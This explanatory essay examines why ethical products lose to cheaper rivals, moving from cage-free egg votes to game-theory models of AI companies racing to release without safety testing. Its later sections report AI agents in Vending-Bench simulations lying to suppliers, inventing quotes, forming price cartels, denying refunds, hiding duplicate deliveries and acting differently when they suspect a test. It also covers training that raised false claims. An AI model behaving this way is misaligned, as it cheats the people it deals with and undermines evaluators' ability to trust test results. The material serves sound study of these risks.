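The voters and the shoppers might simply be different people, since vegans can vote against cages but don't buy eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested this with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. About 80 percent of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it, as Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*

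Another possibility is that people buy caged eggs by mistake. The experiment gave this some support, since clearer information about the eggs narrowed the gap. Even then, the share of people who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks that were made with cage-free eggs.

Vukina and colleagues think the main reason is that animal welfare is a public good: everyone who cares about hens benefits when conditions improve, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose cage-free eggs cost d dollars a dozen more than caged ones, and a person would pay w dollars to prevent the production of one dozen caged eggs, no matter who eats them. By buying cage-free eggs, the person pays d and prevents one dozen. They will do so only if

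**w > d**

A ban also costs the person d, but it prevents the N dozens that other people would have bought as well. The person will vote for it if

**w × (N + 1) > d**

If d is $1 and N is 999, a shopper must value hens' welfare at more than $1 a dozen to buy cage-free eggs, but a voter who values it at just over a tenth of a cent a dozen will support the ban. Suppose also that 39 percent of people don't care about hens at all, and that the value the rest put on hens' welfare is spread evenly between zero and $1.30 a dozen. Then 14 percent buy cage-free eggs and about 61 percent vote for the ban. The numbers were chosen to resemble California's, so the match isn't evidence for the theory, but the example shows that a large gap between buying and voting can arise without anyone being confused or hypocritical.

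The theory predicts a wider gap where the price difference is larger. Vukina and colleagues combined voting results with records of egg purchases and found that the gap depended on the price difference and on how concern for animals varied among consumers.

The cookie experiment is evidence against the theory. A ban that covers more people does more good, so the gap should be wider in larger groups, but the experiment found a wider gap in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty. In the model, the gap is proportional to N/(N + 1), where N is the number of other group members who would buy the caged product. If all of them would, that fraction is 0.8 in a group of five and 0.98 in a group of fifty. The predicted increase is therefore modest, which makes the objection weaker than it seems, although the result still went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

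Lusk's remaining explanation is that people think as citizens when they vote and as consumers when they shop. He admits that this may be intellectually unsatisfying, since it mostly restates the puzzle. Whichever explanation is right, low sales of an ethical product are weak evidence that the public doesn't mind the harm that competing products cause.

After the votes banned the cheaper cookie, between 22 and 43 percent of earlier cookie buyers bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. Egg producers fear the same loss of sales, though a household can give up a cookie more easily than eggs.

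### Pledges, bans and lawsuits

Between the two Californian votes, large food companies began promising to switch to cage-free eggs. In 2015 McDonald's pledged to switch within ten years in the United States and Canada, and it finished the American switch early. Walmart followed in 2016 with a target of 2025, but made it conditional on supply, affordability and customer demand. Demand was the weakest of the three. *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?*, an article in the magazine Choices, points out that some people who support such pledges still want the cheaper eggs when they shop.

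A restaurant chain can keep a cage-free promise more easily than a grocer can. Eggs are a small part of the price of a breakfast, and the restaurant's customers can't order the same breakfast with caged eggs. A grocer that stops selling caged eggs may lose thrifty shoppers to a nearby supermarket that still sells them.

State laws removed that risk within each state's borders. Proposition 2 applied only to farms in California, so farmers elsewhere could have undercut them with caged eggs. A later state law extended the rules to imported eggs, starting in 2015, and Proposition 12 also covers all eggs sold in the state. The bans on importing white phosphorus matches had solved the same problem. Vukina and colleagues cite a count of 19 state measures on farm animal welfare in 11 states, ten of which dealt with laying hens or their eggs.

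By 2024, about 40 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages. The pledges and the laws took effect over roughly the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The laws depend on continued political support. When bird flu drove egg prices to record levels in early 2025, Nevada temporarily suspended its ban on caged eggs.

Producers have challenged the sales bans in court because the bans raise costs for farmers in other states. The most important case concerned pork, which Proposition 12 also covers. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that the law did not violate the Constitution's protection of trade between states. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice sued California over its egg rules, arguing that a federal egg inspection law overrides them.

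Fair-trade coffee stayed a niche product because, for most buyers, b was too small to change what they bought, even though the cost gap was small. Cage-free eggs were also a niche product while shoppers could choose, because k·b was smaller than c for most of them. Sales bans then displaced caged eggs in states such as California, largely through imitation, as farmers changed their barns and stayed in business.

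## Models and experiments on racing: when safety costs time

Unlike egg farmers, AI developers mainly lose time when they make their products safer, because a model that spends six months in testing reaches customers six months late. The delay does little harm if those customers are still available, but a lot if they stay with whichever developer released first. A lasting gain in customers or data from releasing first is called a first-mover advantage, and losing it is part of the cost gap (c in the inequality).

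*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead in AI may last. Users' prompts and corrections help the developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can also use it to program the next one. And customers who switch have to start again with an assistant that hasn't learned their habits.

### A race between two companies

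Suppose two companies have each built a new AI model for a market worth 10. If both test carefully, or both rush, they get 5 each. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Rushing also carries an expected loss of 2 from accidents the company would have to pay for. The table shows what a company ends up with.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 6 | 3 |

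A company does better by rushing whether its rival waits (6 rather than 5) or rushes (3 rather than 2). Both companies therefore rush and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result. If the expected loss is 4, rushing brings a company 4 instead of 5 when its rival waits, and 1 instead of 2 when its rival rushes, so both wait. They also wait if the loss stays at 2 but sales are split only 6 to 4 in favor of the company that goes first. Rushing then brings 4 instead of 5 when the rival waits, and 3 instead of 4 when the rival rushes. In this game, a company rushes only if the sales it gains by going first are worth more than the expected loss. Liability can raise the loss, and making it easier for customers to switch later reduces the gain.

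Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started the formal study of such races in AI with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) summarises their model as a contest between several teams to build the first successful AI. A team that takes more precautions is less likely to come first, and the winner's precautions determine the risk of catastrophe.

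Some writers doubt that real developers face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If so, even a selfish developer could be better off waiting. A model can show what follows from the payoffs it assumes, but researchers need separate evidence that companies face those payoffs.

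### Beta tests, liability and the date of release

Choi and colleagues derive the payoffs from assumptions about how companies learn whether a product is safe. In their two-period model, a company can release its product in the first period, or run a beta test (a trial before public release) and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product earns a profit in each period it is on sale. If the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster as soon as it is released, and the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

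The beta test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. If a product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe and the test catches 80 percent of unsafe products, a clean result lowers that chance to about 20 percent.

If one company's product proves dangerous, the other's probably is too, because AI developers use similar methods and many products are built on the same few models.

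Take the simplest case, in which tests are perfect and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. Let the chance that they are unsafe be 55 percent. A safe product with the whole market to itself earns 100 per period, a disaster costs a company with the whole market 100, and a company that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market. The model then gives each company these expected profits over the two periods:

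| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | 22.5 | 9 |
| Company releases at once | 26 | 17.5 |

A company that releases an untested product expects to lose 10 in the first period, because it has a 45 percent chance of earning 100 and a 55 percent chance of losing 100. But if the product is safe, the company also gets 80 percent of the second period's market. That prospect is worth 36 on average, so the company expects to gain 26 overall. Both companies therefore release at once, in what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Each expects to earn 17.5, compared with 22.5 if both had waited.

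Correlation between the companies' risks makes the race worse, because a lead over a rival is only worth having if the rival will also have a safe product to sell. Both products are safe 45 percent of the time when the risks are linked, compared with only 20 percent if they were independent. With independent risks and the other numbers unchanged, each company does best by copying its rival, so both may wait or both may rush for fear of missing out.

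Imperfect tests can instead make companies wait too long to release a product. Selling a product reveals dangers that a beta test misses, so a company may prefer to let its rival go first and learn from the result. If both do this, neither releases early, even when releasing early would earn them more in total.

Choi and colleagues find three regimes. They work them out for the case where both periods count equally and a disaster costs a company as much as a safe product earns in one period:

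| Chance that a product is unsafe | What competition can cause |
|---|---|
| 55% | A race to the bottom, if the first mover keeps more than 61% of the market |
| 60% | A race to the bottom, if the first mover keeps more than 75% |
| 67% to 73% | Too little early release |
| Above 73% | No distortion, since nobody releases early with or without competition |

When the first-mover share is smaller, at 55 or 60 percent, there can be too little early release instead. Whether either problem occurs also depends on test quality and the correlation between the products. The table assumes that companies avoid a race when each would wait if the other did. Without that assumption, races are more common.

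These distortions are departures from what would maximize the two companies' combined profit, which may differ from what is best for society. If a disaster would do enormous harm to other people and both periods count equally, society is better off with no early release. In that case, the companies' reluctance to go first reduces their profit but protects everyone else.

Liability can bring the companies' joint interest into line with society's. For every 1 a safe product earns its maker, let consumers gain C, and let a disaster do total harm D. The right liability is

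**L = D / (1 + C)**

If the company gains 1, consumers gain 4 and the harm is 50, the company should pay 10. It receives a fifth of the product's benefits, so it weighs them correctly against the risk if it also pays for a fifth of the harm. This means λ in the inequality should be 0.2. A company that had to pay for all the harm would hold back some products that are worth their risk to society.

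This formula is enough for a monopoly, but two competitors may still race because each also gains by taking customers from the other. In the worked example, a disaster's cost to the company would have to rise from 100 to about 131 before waiting became the better choice whatever the rival did. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Where that isn't enough, they see a case for direct regulation. The companies in their model are identical and choose only when to release, so it can't show whether competition changes how much companies spend on making products safer.

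### Disasters that would hit every developer

So far, each company has suffered only from accidents with its own product. Some AI researchers worry about catastrophes that would ruin every developer, including the careful ones. Even this shared danger might not make all of them slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shared danger would not deter companies from racing, because it enters every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide whether to move first. The two-company game shows how this can happen. Suppose each rushed release also reduces the other company's payoff by 2. If both rush, each now gets 1 instead of 3. But a company still gets 6 instead of 5 by rushing when its rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival rushes. Rushing therefore still gains a company 1 in either case, the same as without the shared harm.

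*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by modeling two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up, and both companies then advance at the pace of that research. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

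Suppose that two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing company. Slowing to the pace of safety research then lowers their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the annual risk of disaster from racing is constant, the companies gain by slowing down together only when that risk exceeds 5 percent. Even then, one of them may be tempted to resume racing.

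Secrecy makes breaking away more attractive, because a company that can hide its best model for longer builds a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour more openness about the models that companies keep in-house.

### How much a common speed limit might achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three companies racing to take AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calibrates the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, if one rule set the pace for all three companies to maximise their joint return, the process would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

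The calculation turns on how much safer another month must make things before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, a month is worthwhile if it cuts the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing company demands 33 times as much:

**3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25**

The 0.25 is multiplied by 3 because each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The rest of the sum reflects competition for customers. A month's lead improves a company's odds against each of its two rivals by about 7.5 percent, and the prize for winning makes up half of the value at stake.

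Gan chose the 7.5 percent so that racing companies in the model would devote half of their computing power to research, as the calibration assumes. The contest's large role in the results therefore partly follows from this choice. The size of that role also depends on which change is calculated first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each company is first made to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement.

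More safety work alone reduces the risk less than a limit on speed does. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, because the companies respond by racing faster. All of these probabilities follow from the scenario and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out what customers gain from AI before the race ends.

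### More rivals, promises to go slowly and subsidies

If competition causes the race, fewer competitors might make it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this view. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies moves resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

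When more than a certain number of companies compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

Mattias Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. In Polborn's own model, each company chooses how few restrictions to put on its AI, and the least restricted system determines the risk for everyone. A monopolist is safest, but companies can be most reckless when there are two of them, and adding more makes them more careful. With N equally strong companies, the advantage from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two companies, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. As N grows, the harm a catastrophe would do to each company shrinks much less than this advantage, provided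 that the company fears the catastrophe far more than it values the prize.

Gan's calibration mostly agrees with the later paper. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the incentive to race weakens beyond three companies, much as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rises because there are more sources of danger. Whether a merger would make AI safer therefore depends on whether each extra developer adds a new danger or the most reckless developer determines the overall risk.

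The models also differ on what a single careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, a company in their model that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up or slow down in response, depending on the size of the prize relative to what every survivor keeps. With the baseline numbers, a small act of restraint has no effect, and a large one slows rivals only partly. Even a cautious company therefore has a reason to ask for rules that also bind its rivals.

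Subsidies could help a company pay for both speed and safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of compute, the computing power that developers use for both performance and safety work. Making compute cheaper for everyone may improve or reduce safety. Suppose that doubling the compute spent on performance raises performance by 41 percent, that safety work benefits equally from compute, and that each 1 percent of extra performance makes a system about 2 percent less safe. A developer that doubles its compute for both purposes then worsens its odds of avoiding a disaster by 29 percent. If each 1 percent of extra performance instead made the system only 0.5 percent less safe, the odds would improve by 19 percent.

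A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely by intensifying the competition. It often reduces safety when it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve.

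Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that extra resources always speed up AGI, but their effect on risk depends on the number of companies. That effect changes direction at the point where AGI's expected value turns negative. With few companies, extra resources can make the race safer. This suggests limiting the number of developers and supporting those that remain. Choi and colleagues would instead help academics and open-weight developers, which could bring in more competitors.

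The disagreement is partly about what happens when developers are evenly matched. Jensen and colleagues find that narrowing the gap between developers encourages them to cut corners if safety greatly reduces performance. Gan finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every advance immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Evenly matched developers are therefore dangerous only if one of them can still get ahead. Real open-weight releases allow this, since companies publish late and keep some research private.

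### What people did in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

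If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were tied.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could still lose everything. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. From these rules one can work out what fixed strategies earn on average, over the expected nine rounds:

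| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

A player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival earned only about 5 points. So at 60 or 90 percent, a player choosing between these two strategies did best by matching the rival.

The odds that participants chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did a participant's general willingness to take risks, although the experimenters had expected both to matter.

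The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, with a tie as the dividing point. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves. A lead did not have this effect on participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The experimenters had not planned the analysis of race position in advance and describe it as exploratory.

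Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in every group, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while an unsafe AI may harm outsiders. People playing for points online also have no customers or regulators, and no reputation to protect. The results make it plausible that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but they are weak evidence of how often an AI company would take such a risk.

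In most of these races, the more careful developer loses sales to its rival or starts rushing too, because the first-mover advantage makes c larger than λ·h. The more careful developer wins, and rivals copy it, only when the expected loss from rushing exceeds the gain from going first.

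## AI agents competing for profit in simulated markets

In the racing game, people played AI companies. In other experiments, AI systems run a business themselves as agents, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. These experiments test the system's conduct rather than the developer's, and can show whether an agent that tells the truth and refunds its customers earns less than one that doesn't.

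An agent's lies mostly hurt people other than its owner, such as a supplier who cuts a price to match an invented quote. So b in the inequality can be negative for the business using the agent.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, gives an AI agent $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The agent searches for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. The run ends early if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay the $2 daily fee for the site.

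Some of the simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, and reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent's instructions say that only its final bank balance counts, and have at times included the phrase "do whatever it takes" to maximise it. Epoch AI, a research group, reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best AI result so far.

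In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each is scored alone. In July 2026 the agents knew their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also report problems to "management". Сизов (2026) writes in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that management always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. For one earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena's instructions included a threat to shut down agents that fell behind, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company's work for Anthropic, which developed the model.

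Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest drink and don't know how the agent treated its suppliers, so k·b is close to zero. Agents don't have to pay for the harm they do, so λ is zero. An honest agent can therefore win only if honesty doesn't reduce its profit or if it is skilled enough to make up the loss.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, set a record with an average balance of $8,018. The previous best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had made just under $5,500. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. It also lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Its successor, Opus 4.7, did the same and made $10,937.

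In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a vending machine alone ($7,524), but beat it when the two competed in Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) credits GPT-5.5 with "clean tactics", citing Sam Altman, who had an interest in saying so because he runs OpenAI. Later posts by Andon Labs mostly support him, reporting that GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and never accepted an invitation to fix prices in five Arena games in June.

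Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier Claude models, and that testers found none of the lying or power-seeking seen before. The model also earned much less. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left the vending machine almost empty, and it priced Coke well above its competitors' and kept that price after sales stopped.

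Fable 5, the next Claude model after Opus 4.8, behaved worse and still did badly, which weakens the case from earlier results that better conduct greatly reduces profit. It invented a competing offer to push down a supplier's price and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in the five June games and that it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

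Opus 5 then set a new record of $11,182 in July while running its machine alone. It proposed or joined a cartel in each of six Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Andon counted 11 truces with other agents broken by Opus 5, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Sol still won, with a balance of about $7,400, compared with $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed.

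Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. For that one practice, the cost gap was small.

However, Sol was dishonest with its rivals. When all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50, it persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty.

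Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded when tested in September, and that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

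Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut Opus 5.5's cost per soda by 26 percent. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate deliveries. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

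OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Andon says never lied, has the highest balance of all. The table gives average balances for models running a machine alone.

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds, joined cartels |
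| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds, joined cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below $7,343 | Joined some cartels, no lies found |

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, ranked only 12th in a vending-machine simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and haggled weakly.

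### Skill, chance and suspicion

The table cannot show how much profit honesty costs, because the models differ in much more than honesty. Opus 4.8 was easy to cheat, which is a lack of skill. But Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, so its lower prices may have come partly from lying and partly from better haggling.

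How much a model reasons can also affect its profits more than its ethics do. When the testers reran Opus 4.8 at a lower reasoning setting, it made much more money, though still less than Opus 4.7. They suspect that long reasoning at the higher setting had filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and forgot details.

Each average comes from only five or six runs. Opus 4.6, the dishonest model, made $494 more than GPT-5.5, but the leaderboard lists a margin of error of about $1,350 for each model's average, so that lead could easily be luck. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, and the margin of error on Opus 5's average was $2,094.

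The counts of misconduct are also small. In 24 further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. However, a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

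Many models suspect that they are in a simulation, which can make them behave worse or better. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to join a cartel because the simulation might punish it, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that behaves well because it fears a hidden penalty may behave worse once it learns there is none, while one that cheats because nobody real is hurt may behave better in a real shop.

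A better-controlled experiment would run one model many times under the same market conditions and change only its rules of conduct. The difference in average balance would be how much money those rules cost that model.

### Moloch's Bargain: training on what audiences prefer

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained two small open-weight models to win over simulated audiences, and compared the models before and after training. The title refers to "Meditations on Moloch", an essay in which Scott Alexander uses the name of an ancient god for competition that makes everyone worse off.

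Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for real products from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people chose between them. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played these people based on short personality descriptions.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model only on the more popular of two versions of a pitch, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions, so it could learn which part of a pitch people liked.

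They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version, so a 50 percent win rate is a tie. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims by comparing them with the original material, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
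|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, the model said it was soft silicone, which was not in the product description. Training also made campaign statements more populist and social media posts slightly more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour.

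The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain showed a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation. The election figures also combine results from two models. The social media figures both come from Qwen, which gained 7.5 points of engagement while its disinformation rose by 188.6 percent, nearly tripling.

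Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so the 14 percent rise means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23.

Deception also did not always accompany success. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misleading pitches by 57 percent but improved its sales by only 0.08 points. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The training may teach a vivid, specific style that persuades people and sometimes leads a small model to invent details. If so, better fact-checking might remove most of the false claims with little loss of sales. El and Zou did not train a model to be both persuasive and truthful, so their experiment can't show how many sales a model would lose by being honest.

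Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). But like the simulated shoppers, they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The experiment leaves out returns, reviews and repeat purchases, which are the main ways buyers punish false claims, such as calling a watch case silicone when it isn't. Human users can also reward a model for telling them what they want to hear, even when they use it every day.

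### The argument from natural selection

El and Zou's training works a little like natural selection, in that a model produces variations, an audience picks some, and training passes those on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the whole AI industry may work this way. Evolution needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems vary, developers base new systems on successful old ones, and customers buy more of those that perform best. If deceiving people or gaining power helps a system perform, Hendrycks expects such behavior to become more common, whatever any single developer intends.

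Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose agents spread in proportion to what they earn, and dishonest ones earn a fraction s more each round. After n rounds,

**odds of dishonesty = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ**

If dishonest agents start with 1 percent of the market and earn 10 percent more than honest agents, they reach half of it after about 48 rounds. If they earn 1 percent more, it takes about 460 rounds. But if honest agents earn more, dishonest agents disappear under the same formula. The argument therefore depends on which agents earn more, and the vending results don't establish which do.

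Developers also choose which traits to pass on, and vending profits aren't their only criterion. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though it made less money than Opus 5, and it stopped joining cartels. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, Claude's conduct improved, got worse and partly improved again within half a year. These changes are too uneven, and the period too short, to show steady selection in either direction. Hendrycks's argument also concerns the longer run, in which other developers may outcompete those that accept lower profits.

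### Reputation, reporting and repeat custom

People have lived with the same temptation for a long time, and much of their honesty in business depends on others finding out. Suppose a lie saves an agent g dollars, the supplier discovers it with probability q and then refuses to deal with the agent again, and the relationship is worth v dollars a month for the T months that remain. Honesty pays if

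**q × v × T > g**

On 200 sodas, Opus 5.5's invented quote would save $70. If being caught would mean losing a supplier worth $40 a month for ten more months, lying loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 17.5 percent. With one month left, only $40 is at stake, so lying is profitable even if discovery is certain. A test that ends on a known date and counts only the final balance therefore encourages cheating near the end.

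Reputation also lets buyers punish a seller who has cheated someone else. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an experienced seller offer matched lots of old postcards under an established name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 percent more to the established name. An honest seller with a similar premium could cover extra costs of up to about 8 percent of the price.

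In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents take turns deciding how much to give to a partner, who received twice what the giver lost. Each agent could see how its partner had recently treated others, and the most successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned significantly more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Letting agents spend resources to punish each other raised earnings only in the Claude groups.

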